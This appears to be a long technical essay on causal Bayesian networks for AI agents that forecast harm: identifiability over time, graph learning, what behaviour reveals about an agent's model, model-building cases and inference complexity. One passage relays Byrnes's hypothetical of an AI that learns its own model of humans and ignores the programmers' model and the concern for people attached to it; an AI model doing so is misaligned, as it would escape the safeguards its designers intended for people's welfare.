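Blondel and colleagues base an algorithm on this distinction. For static confounders, the algorithm joins four copies of the time slice, from two steps before the action to one step after it. It runs the ID algorithm on this short graph to find how the slice after the action depends on the slice before. If ID succeeds, its result is the one matrix that changes in the forecast, and the usual transition matrix is used for the remaining days. For dynamic confounders, the algorithm must also call ID for every later step, on a graph that grows each time, so a forecast for 25 days ahead takes about 25 calls instead of one.

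This basic version sometimes reports failure even when the effect is identifiable, because it tries to identify the action's effect on every variable in the next slice. If maintenance had an unidentifiable effect on staff overtime, the algorithm would fail to predict overloads too. A refined version keeps only the variables that can influence the outcome.

The running times that Blondel and colleagues give look too low, because they grow only polynomially with the number of variables. Three yes-or-no variables need an 8 × 8 matrix, and twenty need one with about a trillion entries. Blondel and colleagues concede in their conclusion that evaluating the formula generally takes time exponential in the number of variables.

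It is harder to decide how much of the past to include. With static confounders, a few slices are enough, because these confounders can't prevent identification outside the slice in which the agent acts. With dynamic confounders, Blondel and colleagues suggest predicting a single effect by running the ID algorithm on only the slices from one step before the action up to the outcome. They rely on a lemma that any effect identifiable in the full graph is identifiable in this shorter one. But their shortcut needs the converse, that any effect identifiable in the shorter graph is identifiable in the full one, which is false.

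As a counterexample, suppose hidden causes link today's maintenance to yesterday's staffing, yesterday's staffing to the fuel price two days ago, that price to yesterday's demand, and yesterday's demand to today's overload. Maintenance, staffing and demand also affect the overload directly, and the fuel price affects the next day's demand. A graph of only yesterday and today omits the fuel price from two days ago, which breaks the chain, so the ID algorithm returns a formula for the effect of maintenance on overload. Adding the earlier day completes the chain, and the effect is no longer identifiable.

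Jahn, Karnik and Schulman (2025), in *Causal Identification in Time Series Models*, take up this problem. Without a limit on how far back to look, checking an effect in a model of the climate would mean processing the Earth's whole history. They prove that a fixed number of past slices is always enough:

C = L × 2^(Lw) × (Lw + 1)^(2Lw + 2)

Here w is the number of variables in each slice and L is the longest delay of any direct or hidden influence. The proof relies on the graph repeating, which means that if a hedge stretches far enough into the past, two of its slices must have the same pattern of connections. Cutting out everything between them and joining the ends leaves a shorter hedge, and one can repeat this until the hedge fits within the limit.

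For three variables and a delay of one day, C is 524,288 days, or about 1,400 years. Jahn and colleagues suspect that far fewer slices are enough, since the worst graphs they could construct need a number of slices that grows only in proportion to w. Their theorem also makes it possible to decide with a finite computation whether an effect is identifiable at every future delay, which can't be established by checking delays one at a time. In a seven-variable graph of theirs, every effect of an action up to one step ahead is identifiable, but one effect five steps ahead is not.

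The theorem also covers cases where the chain of hidden causes starting from the action never ends, as when persistent weather influences maintenance every day. Blondel and colleagues' complete algorithm assumes that this chain ends after finitely many steps. The methods in both papers test whether perfect statistics would determine the effect, but real records are finite. Jahn and colleagues note that for some graphs the amount of data needed to use the formula grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

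### Learning the graph itself

These methods all start from a causal graph, which somebody has to draw or learn from data. Programs that learn graphs look for patterns of independence, or score each candidate by how well it fits the data minus a penalty for complexity. As with the two versions of the grid, several graphs can fit equally well. Time order removes some ambiguity, because an arrow between slices can only point forwards, but it doesn't settle the direction of arrows within a slice or show that an arrow exists.

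A hidden common cause can make one variable appear to cause another. Granger causality, a popular test, checks whether the past of one variable improves predictions of another. Suppose a fault makes a transformer vibrate today and causes an overload tomorrow. The vibration sensor's readings would pass the test, but muffling the sensor would not prevent the overload. Jahn and colleagues add that confounding can appear even when the data include every relevant variable, if the measurements are too far apart in time.

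Slow sampling can also hide real arrows. Suppose A affects B an hour later, B affects C an hour after that, and A varies at random from hour to hour. Someone who records all three every two hours will find that A predicts C and that B is unrelated to either. An agent learning from these records would conclude that controlling B is pointless, even though A affects C only through B. Blondel and colleagues mention work showing that slower samples can reveal the faster process under some conditions. Users also commonly set a maximum delay beyond which the program looks for no arrows. They usually choose this limit by trial and error, and Jahn and colleagues warn that it can distort the estimated effects.

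Even with ideal data, finding the best graph is hard. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10^18. David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the best-scoring Bayesian network is NP-hard, even when each variable is limited to two parents. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the ban on cycles, which makes the best parents for one variable depend on the parents chosen for all the others.

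If every arrow runs from one time slice to the next, the graph can't contain a cycle, so a program can choose each variable's parents separately. With 20 variables and at most three parents each, the program has to score 1,351 sets of parents per variable, or about 27,000 in all. Arrows within a slice can form cycles, which makes the search hard again, and such arrows are difficult to avoid if the time step is long.

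An agent also has to work out which variables to put in the graph. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) say that it must infer the network, the parameters of each mechanism and the current values of the hidden variables together. They consider current methods limited, but point to AXIOM, a program that learns a model of objects and masters simple arcade games within 10,000 steps. Games are a favourable case because the program can try any move repeatedly and its mistakes do no harm.

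Published accuracy figures for graph-learning programs may not hold for real systems. Scoring a learned graph requires knowing the true one, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible for a real system. The simulation may satisfy the program's assumptions about noise, sampling and hidden causes when the real system doesn't. Dash's bathtub example met most of these assumptions, and his program still found the right graphs only in snapshots taken at suitable times. An agent can test individual arrows by acting, for example by taking a power line out of service to see whether overloads follow, but the test has real consequences, including any overloads it causes.

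### Do capable agents have causal models?

An agent might learn a causal graph implicitly. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model. They prove this by recovering the model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose a program can insure against an overload each day. The insurance costs 10 and pays 100 if there is an overload, so it is worth buying when the risk is above 0.1. Someone tells the program that, with probability q, the line will be out regardless of the weather, and that otherwise an outside intervention will prevent any overload. The risk is then q times the program's estimate of P(overload | do(line = out)). A program that knows the true value, 25%, buys insurance when q is above 0.4. Anyone who sees it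 switch at 0.4 can divide 0.1 by 0.4 to recover the 25%. Its choices under other interventions reveal the rest of the tables and the arrows.

The result is approximate if the agent is slightly worse than optimal. If the program may lose up to 1 unit compared with the best choice, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.36 and q = 0.44, and the estimate would lie between 22.7% and 27.8%. Richens and Everitt show that the error grows in proportion to the loss for small losses, and that weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for good decisions after such changes.

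The theorem requires the agent to do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, and under random mixtures of those interventions. It also requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment. The result then holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include environments in which a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average, since an agent that maximises expected utility can ignore that variable.

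More importantly for an agent that plans, the decision must not affect the environment. Buying insurance meets this condition, but taking a line out of service doesn't. We therefore can't use the theorem directly to tell whether an agent has learned the effects of its own actions. Richens and several co-authors went further in 2025, according to a summary by Bellot and colleagues. They showed that an agent must have a world model if its losses stay within a limit on a diverse enough set of simple goal-directed tasks. An agent that performs well on a few familiar tasks doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem.

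An agent with such a model also won't necessarily foresee harm. Richens and Everitt recover only the variables that influence the agent's utility. If a grid program's score depends only on overloads, the program can be perfectly robust and have no variable for a hospital. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can find the model inside the program, or that the program uses it before acting.

### What behaviour reveals about an agent's model

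The recovery procedure requires observing the agent's decisions under every intervention. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from watching the agent in only one environment or a few. They assume that the agent has a structural causal model, that it chooses the best decision according to this model, and that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

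Their medical program from the previous section meets these conditions. The question was how it would rate two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is kept high by another drug. Of the original patients, 40% had high blood pressure. For the other 60%, the data don't show what the treatments would have done at high blood pressure, so the same reasoning applies as for the missing weather records. The program's estimate of the success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for one treatment and from 40% to 100% for the other. Because these ranges overlap, an observer can't rule out the program choosing either treatment.

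Weaker assumptions allow a wider range of results. The table shows, for each treatment, the largest margin in percentage points by which the program could rate it below the other.

| What the observer assumes | First treatment | Second treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program's predictions match the data exactly | 80 | 40 |
| They match to within 0.1 | 88 | 55 |
| The program pursues a related goal, met in at least 90% of recorded successes | 82 | 64 |
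| Some mechanism has changed, and nobody knows how | 100 | 100 |

In the last case, the original behaviour gives no information about what the program will prefer. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds for any agent that knows only which mechanisms have changed and has no data from the new environment. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of what it might prefer, particularly if those environments include experiments on the variables that will change.

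Behaviour says somewhat more about the harm an agent expects to cause in the environment where the observer watched it. When outcomes are simply good or bad, the upper bound on harm from the previous section applies to what the agent expects, and there is also a lower bound:

max(0, G₀ − G) ≤ harm ≤ min(G₀, 1 − G)

where G is the probability of a good outcome under the action and G₀ is the same probability under the baseline. The published inequality has different terms and can't be right, because it assigns a harm of 1 to an action that always succeeds when the baseline also always succeeds. The version here follows from the paper's own definition of harm.

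For maintenance on the grid, the bounds are 17.6% and 25%, the values under models A and B. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to another group. But no amount of behaviour can show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or even that it believes they are close to fair.

The procedure of Richens and Everitt recovers a causal Bayesian network, and models A and B have the same one, so watching the agent under every possible intervention would not resolve the remaining uncertainty about harm. To find out which model the grid program uses, someone would have to examine its internal workings or build the program around a known structural model.

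## Building a model of a large real system

To build a program around a known causal model, somebody has to choose the variables, draw the arrows and fill in the tables. The first three grid variables need only seven probabilities (one for the weather, two for the line and four for the overload), but real systems need far more.

### How many numbers a model needs

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents has a table of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, with one probability in each, so 50 such variables need 400 probabilities, whereas a single table of every combination of the 50 variables would have about 10^15 entries. The same tables apply every day, so a forecast for a year needs no more tables than a forecast for a week.

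If each variable has v possible values and p parents, its table needs v^p × (v − 1) probabilities. For 50 variables, the totals are:

| Values per variable | 3 parents | 5 parents | 10 parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 51,200 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 24,300 | 5.9 million |
| 5 | 25,000 | 625,000 | 2 billion |
| 10 | 450,000 | 45 million | 4.5 trillion |

Data can fill in the common rows, but the rows that matter most for a disaster often have the least data. Suppose an overload has three causes, each present on 5% of days, independently of the others. All three coincide about once in 22 years, so ten years of daily records probably contain no example.

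Modellers usually replace large tables with formulas. In a "noisy-OR", each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect has a small chance of occurring without any of them. A variable with ten parents then needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

A noisy-OR can't represent causes whose combined effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. On the grid, the overload risk is 2% on a mild day with the line in service. Heat alone raises it to 20%, and taking the line out of service alone raises it to 10%. A noisy-OR that matches these three figures predicts a 27% risk on a hot day with the line out, but the true figure is 60%. An equation that adds the two effects predicts 28%. An agent using either formula would underestimate that risk by more than half.

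### A model built with experts

The arrows and numbers can come from people who know each part of the system. Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, used a dynamic Bayesian network to compare policies that might help households afford enough food. They started with outcomes that local council officers cared about, then asked what directly affects those outcomes, what affects those causes, and so on. The resulting network has 16 nodes, including household income, food costs, energy costs and unemployment.

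They then divided the nodes among nine expert panels. The Met Office, for example, would supply weather forecasts to the panel on food supply, which would inform the panel on food costs. Each panel would pass on a short summary, such as an average and a variance, and could revise its own part without disturbing the others. If flooding affects both food production and distribution, it needs its own panel, or two panels might make conflicting forecasts of the same floods.

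For their proof of concept, Barons and colleagues filled in for the panels with simple equations and public data. Health is measured by hospital admissions with malnutrition, and education by the share of pupils classed as disadvantaged. Both depend on household income and food costs. The equations have 41 coefficients, which can drift from year to year, and the data cover only 2008 to 2018, or 11 values for each of 17 variables. The model gave these scores, where lower is better:

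| Policy | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.2400 |
| Food costs rise by 25% | 0.2808 |
| Food costs fall by 25% | 0.2091 |
| Food costs fall by 15% and incomes rise by 15% | 0.2232 |
| Food production output falls by 25% | 0.2161 |

Barons and colleagues describe the variable in the last score as related to prices, so the score need not mean that producing less food reduces malnutrition, which would be strange. The scores leave out the cost of the policies, which Barons and colleagues expect officials to weigh separately.

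A reader can follow every step by which harm arises in this model. Higher oil prices raise energy costs, which raise food costs, which raise malnutrition. This also makes mistakes easy to find. The number of frosty days has its own equation but appears in no other, so a hard winter has no effect on food costs, although the panel on food supply is supposed to use the weather. It is also unclear why cheaper food would make fewer pupils count as disadvantaged, since that depends largely on eligibility for free school meals, which is based on family income or benefits. Barons and colleagues later used the gap in attainment between disadvantaged pupils and others instead.

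The modellers compare the model with the same years' data they used to fit it, which doesn't test its forecasts. They also concede that the condition that lets panels learn from data separately almost always fails when there are unobserved confounders or missing data. The scores therefore show what the assumed equations imply, and a council would need much stronger evidence before relying on them. Social unrest, one of the outcomes the officers had chosen, is missing because no data were available.

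### Models assembled from text

Expert models take a long time to build. For a British government report on obesity, 100 experts spent six months gathering data, assembling models and studying policies. *World Modelers*, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, aimed to cut that time to weeks or even hours. It planned to connect dozens of models by thousands of pathways and to make projections one to five years ahead, beginning with food insecurity.

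One of its pipelines builds a dynamic Bayesian network from ordinary text. *Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi* (Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a sentence about how significantly increased conflict in South Sudan forced many families to flee. Three programs process the sentence in turn.

1. Eidos finds a word that signals causation, here "forced", and uses grammar to identify the cause and the effect. It records that the conflict increased "significantly", attaches the time and place, and matches each phrase to a standard concept, such as "human migration".
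2. INDRA merges statements of the same claim from different documents and programs, and flags contradictions. It gives each claim a belief score, based partly on how often each reading rule has been right in the past.
3. Delphi turns the claims into a network in which each concept is a hidden variable. It links the concepts to measured quantities, such as net migration, and forecasts how these would respond to a rise in conflict.

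The text says that conflict causes migration, but not how strongly. Delphi estimates the strength from a survey in which people put numbers on words like "significantly". The uncertainty bands around the example forecast therefore reflect disagreement about what such words mean. They would be just as wide even if someone had precisely measured the effect of conflict on migration in South Sudan. Belief scores have a similar limitation, because a program can correctly read a report that is wrong.

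MITRE, an independent evaluator, examined a graph of about 20 nodes. It liked that users could trace each arrow to its source, and it found the direction of the forecast changes plausible given the sentences used. It found the choice of starting values and parameters hard to understand. Sharp and colleagues were still developing a numerical test that would compare the model's output with past data. Until a model passes such a test, we can say only that it reproduces the claims in its sources.

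People can correct some of the errors machines make in reading. *A Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics Approach for Qualitative Causal Modeling* (Husain, Proulx and colleagues, 2021) describes Causemos, the programme's main interface for analysts. When a user draws an arrow, Causemos shows the sentences that support it. If it finds none, it can suggest an indirect route, such as from disease to farming through livestock. The user can also delete bad evidence or move it to the right concept.

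Over five days, 20 East African analysts tried Causemos on fictional food crises. They built graphs within 30 to 60 minutes from a collection of 40,000 documents, and said they could consider links that their usual six-week schedule left no time for, such as the one between fuel costs and foreign currency reserves. Nine reported difficulties, including missing concepts, ambiguous arrows and the time it took to correct evidence. Husain and colleagues measured how quickly the analysts worked and what they thought of the tool, but did not test whether the graphs were right.

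An arrow in these graphs shows only whether two quantities move in the same or opposite directions, which isn't enough to predict the overall effect of an action with opposing consequences. If a drought reduces harvests but brings in food aid, the graph doesn't show whether people will have more or less to eat. AIR's *DARPA World Modelers* describes a more quantitative approach to modeling the same region, in which a contractor built 13 models and used the output of some as input to others. For example, it used predicted crop yields to predict malnutrition.

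### Asking a language model

Language models can now suggest arrows without being given a set of documents to read. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs of variables and asked which was the cause. The highest accuracy was 97%, but they found that the models had memorised much of the test set.

Choosing the direction of a known causal link is also easier than drawing a whole graph. A graph of 50 variables has 1,225 pairs, so an error rate of even 3% would mean about 37 mistakes. The model would also have to identify which pairs have no arrow. On the grid, heat damages equipment only by causing overloads, so the correct answer to "does heat cause damage?" is "yes", but that answer doesn't justify a direct arrow from heat to damage.

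Language models can also estimate the probabilities. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 published networks. Asking a model directly for each probability worked better than filling the tables with uniform or random numbers, and the paper suggests using the answers as a starting point where data are scarce. But a uniform table is a weak baseline. For the grid, it would predict an overload on half of all days, while the operators' records show one on 11.4%. Published networks may also appear in a language model's training data, so its estimates may be less accurate for a system that nobody has modelled before.

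### A simulator inside the graph

If the mechanism is well understood, a program can replace the table. *COBRA-PPM* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) describes a dynamic causal Bayesian network for a robot that stacks blocks. Each time step has only a few nodes, which represent the robot's action, the state of the blocks, the robot's observations, and the errors in acting and observing. The state node contains the position, orientation, size and mass of every block, and a physics simulator calculates the next state from the current state and the action.

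To choose where to put a block, the robot considers 25 positions on top of the tower. For each position, it draws 50 samples of where the blocks might be and where the new one might land, and simulates whether the tower stays up. The robot keeps the positions with at least an 80% chance of success and aims for the middle of the most promising ones. Each choice is an intervention, do(A = a), because the robot sets the target position. The model uses a separate error term to represent that the block may land elsewhere.

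Cannizzaro and colleagues tested the model in a different simulator from the one inside it.

| Test | COBRA-PPM | Always aiming for the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting whether a tower will stand (1,000 towers) | 88.6% | Not tested |
| Placing a third block (500 attempts) | 94.2% | 74.4% |
| The same, without placement errors (50 attempts) | 100% | 70% |
| Two blocks in a row on a real robot (5 attempts) | 80% | Not tested |

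These are tests of predictions about actions, which the food models lack. However, the real robot made only five attempts, and four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The model also wrongly assumed equal placement errors in all three directions, with a standard deviation of 1.57 cm. The measured values were 1.79 and 2.77 cm horizontally and 0.15 cm vertically. The robot still did well, probably because three identical cubes leave some room for error.

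### A few large nodes or many small ones

The robot's graph stays small because one node holds the whole physical state. Holtman and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, discussed online whether this would work for a much more capable agent.

Byrnes said he expects advanced AI systems to learn their entire model of the world from scratch. Holtman replied that this assumption leaves out a useful option, because in a causal graph machine learning can produce some tables or functions while programmers write others by hand. Byrnes took this to mean an enormous network with a node for everything from dowsing rods to infinite series. He doubted it could work, because a robot has to add its own nodes when it enters new rooms, handles new objects or invents new ideas.

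The robot's new nodes would have no labels, and nothing would guarantee that it kept using the programmers' nodes as intended. Byrnes worried most about a hand-written model of humans that was meant to make an AI care about people. The AI might apply the model to teddy bears and weigh their "welfare" against that of people. Or it might learn its own model of humans, as it would for a complicated machine, and ignore the hand-written one and the concern for people attached to it.

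Holtman answered that he had no such network in mind. In his planning diagrams, a single node usually stands for a huge part of the present or future state of the world, and the details are inside the learned function L. Programmers write only the structure around L, such as the reward or the number of steps the agent plans ahead. They can change that structure even if nobody understands what L has learned.

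Holtman's reply deals with the size of the graph but leaves Byrnes's concern about people largely unanswered. An agent that avoids harming people needs a function that picks out the people in the predicted state and determines how they are doing. A learned function can still mistake teddy bears for people, and one written by programmers has to work with whatever representation L uses. The robot avoids this problem because its state is a list of blocks in a format its designers chose, so "the tower has fallen" is easy to define.

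Large nodes also limit which interventions the graph can describe. Intervening on a state node replaces the whole state. To predict what would happen if the hospital had a backup generator and the rest of the state were the same, a modeler has to edit that part of the state and run the function again. A physics simulator can usually handle the edited state, but a learned function may give nonsense for a state unlike any in its training data.

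| Form of model | What it keeps | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small nodes from experts | Every step from action to harm | Detail within each node |
| Small nodes from text | The steps, with a source for each arrow | Reliable strengths of effects |
| Large node with a simulator | Physical detail in a known format | Visible arrows between parts of the state |
| Large node with a learned function | Detail that nobody could write by hand | A readable state and any visible path to harm |

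When a single node covers a large part of the system, the agent can still estimate P(harm | do(action)) if it can recognise harm in the predicted state. But the graph no longer shows whether two towns would lose power because the same transformer failed. If the node's value comes from a simulator, somebody could find out by rerunning it with the transformer held intact. With a learned function, they would first have to find where the function represents the transformer, and it may not represent it.

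A compromise is to expand only the nodes that matter for the decision at hand into networks of their own. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) describes doing this with the UK food model, where the node for food costs contains a smaller network for the availability of fruit and vegetables. That availability depends on pollinating insects, which need another network. Similarly, *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) calls for separate supply-chain models for different kinds of food, which together predict what a typical basket costs different groups of poor households.

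### When a coarse variable gives the wrong answer

Combining several quantities into one node can make an intervention ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Suppose a patient with a total of 180 has a 10% risk, each extra 10 units of LDL add one percentage point, and each extra 10 units of HDL remove two. Raising the total to 200 gives a risk of 12% if all the increase is LDL, 6% if it is all HDL, and 9% if it is half of each. The effect of do(total = 200) has no single value until somebody says how to bring it about. (Later drug trials cast doubt on whether raising HDL helps, but the ambiguity arises whenever the two kinds have different effects.)

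The UK food model has the same problem. Its measure of food costs combines the prices of nine groups of food, including cereals, meat, fruit and vegetables. If a policy that makes cereals much cheaper and one that makes vegetables cheaper both lower this measure by 25%, the model gives them the same score, even though they might have very different effects on malnutrition.

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse model agrees with a finer one about interventions. First, we need a rule that translates each detailed state into a coarse one, and a list of the detailed actions that count as carrying out each coarse action. The two models agree if, for every detailed action on the list,

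P(coarse outcome | do(coarse action)) = P(detailed state that translates to that outcome | do(detailed action))

Acting in the detailed model and then summarising the result has to give the same probabilities as acting directly in the coarse model. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* sets out a condition of this kind.

Suppose the line in the grid example is two circuits, A and B. Operators choose between them at random for each day of maintenance, so each accounts for half the outages in any weather.

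| Action | Overload, hot day | Overload, mild day | Overload, any weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take circuit A out | 80% | 15% | 34.5% |
| Take circuit B out | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Take "the line" out (coarse model) | 60% | 10% | 25% |

The coarse model matches the records perfectly and correctly predicts the effect of an order that leaves the choice of circuit to a coin flip. But if a program always sends crews to circuit A because the work there is quicker, the risk is 34.5%, and the model is off by 9.5 percentage points. Collecting more of the same records wouldn't reveal the error, because they don't show which circuit was out. The condition holds if both circuits have the same effect, or if the coin flip is the only action on the list.

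Whether a coarse model is good enough also depends on which outcomes matter. Suppose both circuits had the same 25% overload risk, but an overload with circuit A out cut power to the hospital 20% of the time, while one with circuit B out never did. A single "line" variable would then be fine for predicting overloads, but it would predict a 2.5% risk of the hospital losing power, when the real risk is 5% with circuit A out and zero with circuit B out. A designer who checks the model only against the number of overloads will miss this error, so they should check it against every harm variable.

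Splitting the variable fixes this but makes the tables larger again. Replacing the line with two yes-or-no circuits doubles the overload table from four rows to eight, and a grid with 20 circuits would need a table of about two million rows. Nobody can split every variable, so it makes sense to start with those the agent can set, and to split them wherever different ways of carrying out the same order could harm different people.

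## The cost of predicting and planning

Splitting variables makes a model more accurate but also larger, which matters because an agent has to finish its calculations before it acts. The agent may need to predict what a given plan will cause, track the system's current state from incomplete observations, or search for the best plan. One of these tasks can be easy in a model where another is computationally infeasible.

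### Predicting the outcome of one plan

Over a year, the condition of the grid's equipment can have 2^365 different histories. The matrix method avoids listing them because damage forms a chain, in which each day's condition depends only on the previous day's. According to Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the computation needed for a chain of n variables with v values each is proportional to n × v². A year of forecasts therefore takes about 365 × 2² = 1,460 multiplications.

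No known method is this fast for every network. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks, which means computing exact probabilities from them, is NP-hard, like the search for the best-scoring graph. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

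Cooper's result holds because a Bayesian network can encode a logic puzzle, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Suppose that three switches are each open with probability 0.5, independently of one another, and that a blackout occurs only if three conditions all hold: A or B is open, A is closed or C is open, and B or C is closed. Two of the eight combinations meet all three conditions (only A and C open, or only B open), so the probability of a blackout is 25%. With 50 switches and 200 conditions on three switches each, the network is still small. But to find out whether a blackout is possible, we have to determine whether any of about 10^15 combinations meets every condition, which is the satisfiability problem and is NP-hard.

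Finding the exact probability is harder still, because it requires counting the combinations. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting can be intractable even for kinds of conditions where finding one solution is easy. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) note in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that exact inference is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

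An approximate answer can come with an absolute guarantee, which puts the estimate within ε of the true probability p, or a relative guarantee, which puts it between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that both are NP-hard to provide in general. A relative guarantee is hard to provide because the estimate must be zero exactly when p is zero, so it would show whether a blackout is possible.

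Without observations, an agent can use simulation to guarantee a limit on the absolute error of its estimates with little computation, but this becomes hard once it has observed something. Suppose it has observed a blackout and can estimate the probability that switch A was open with an error below 0.5. An estimate of at least 0.5 shows that A can be open in a blackout, and a lower one shows that A can be closed. The agent fixes A in that position, then does the same for B and each remaining switch. After 50 rounds it has a combination that meets every condition, if one exists. A fast way to make these estimates would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

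Huggins also writes that Roth proved relative approximation #P-complete. That description is probably too strong, because Chakraborty and colleagues find that allowing a relative error makes the problem easier for a program that can call an NP solver.

### Networks that are easy

These proofs concern arbitrary networks, and many networks are much easier. The most important property is treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from a tree. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) defines it in terms of a modified network. The first step links every pair of parents that share a child and drops the arrowheads. The second step adds links until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to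 each other, when the added links are chosen to make that size as small as possible.

A chain has treewidth 1. The standard algorithm makes a table for each fully linked group, so the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. For yes-or-no variables, the largest table has 64 entries at treewidth 5 and about two trillion at treewidth 40. An intervention never raises the treewidth, because it only deletes arrows.

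Giving each variable few parents, as modellers often do to keep treewidth low, doesn't always work. In a 40 × 40 grid where each variable depends on the one to its left and the one above it, no variable has more than two parents, yet the treewidth is at least 40. Even finding the best order in which to process a network's variables is NP-hard, according to CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*.

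Kwisthout and colleagues prove that if the satisfiability problem takes exponential time, no algorithm can be fast on arbitrary networks of large treewidth. This assumption is stronger than the usual one, which is only that satisfiability has no fast solution. They allow that an algorithm might still be fast on a particular class of these networks by exploiting some other feature of that class.

One such feature is the absence of extreme probabilities. In 1997, Dagum and Luby published a fast randomised method with a relative guarantee for networks of this kind. The guarantee applies only if the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities in the table for each value of each variable stays moderate as the network grows. For an overload on the grid, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. But intact equipment never becomes damaged without an overload, so the lowest probability of damage is zero,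 the ratio is infinite, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Engineered systems contain many rules of this form, where one thing can't happen unless another does.

### Tracking the present state

A forecast starts from the present state, which the agent usually can't see in full. The agent therefore keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over all the variables of the current time slice, and updates it first for the passage of time and then for new observations. Suppose the equipment has a 10% chance of being damaged today. With the line in service, the chance for tomorrow is 0.037 + 0.763 × 0.1 = 11.3%. If a vibration sensor then raises an alarm, which it does on 90% of days with damage and 20% of days without, the probability of damage rises to 36.5%.

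The belief state for one yes-or-no variable is a single number. For 50 such variables, it needs a probability for each of 2^50 combinations. These roughly 10^15 entries would fill about nine million gigabytes, even though the model itself may need only a few hundred probabilities. The belief state would need only 50 numbers if the variables stayed independent, but they rarely do.

A shared cause makes variables dependent, as the overload did for the hospital and the pumping station. If one overload can damage two transformers, and each affects other equipment the next day, the dependence spreads to that equipment.

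Boyen and Koller's *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (1998) describes a small network whose variables start out independent and have few arrows between them. By the third time slice, every variable depends on every other. If the agent also observes a common effect, this takes only two slices. Such dependence can be avoided only if the system consists of completely separate parts.

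"Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes" proposes storing a simpler belief state that is slightly wrong. The agent divides the variables into clusters and keeps a separate distribution for each. At every step, it runs the model forward from the product of these distributions and updates on the new observations. It then keeps each cluster's distribution and discards any dependence between clusters. Ten clusters of five yes-or-no variables need 10 × 32 = 320 numbers, while a full joint distribution over all 50 variables needs about 10^15.

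The agent discards something at every step, but the errors don't keep piling up because the system's randomness makes old ones fade. Boyen and Koller measure this with a mixing rate, γ. For two different states today, the overlap between their futures is the sum, over all possible states tomorrow, of the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching each one. γ is the smallest overlap for any pair of states. For intact and damaged equipment, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.037 = 0.237.

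Each step multiplies the existing error by at most 1 − γ. On the grid this is 0.763, the same factor by which the effect of maintenance fades each day. The error here is the relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the estimated probabilities. If each approximation adds at most ε, the total stays below

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

For the grid, the bound is 4.2ε, however long the agent runs. It applies to the error averaged over all the observations the agent might receive. After a very unlikely series of observations, the error can be large, although it then shrinks again.

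The guarantee is much weaker for large systems. If each cluster depends on at most r clusters and influences at most q, counting itself, (γ/r)^q replaces γ. With γ = 0.237 and r = q = 2, the error can reach 71ε. If one cluster is a control centre that influences ten clusters, q rises to 10 and the error can reach almost two billion times ε.

Errors can be far smaller in practice. Boyen and Koller compared three ways of clustering the ten belief-state variables in a model of motorway traffic.

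| Clusters | Average error | Speed compared with exact tracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 + 5, following the structure of the model | 0.0006 | 15 times faster |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1, splitting those groups further | 0.015 | 20 times faster |
| 3 + 3 + 4, ignoring the structure | 0.13 | 20 times faster |

For the best division, the theory guarantees only that the error stays below about 25 million times ε, so the main evidence for the method comes from experiments. These used models small enough to track exactly, so that the method's results could be compared with the exact ones. In a model of a water treatment plant, the method was 31 times faster than exact tracking, with an average error of 0.006. Letting the clusters overlap cut the error to 0.0015, but the method was then only 13 times faster than exact tracking.

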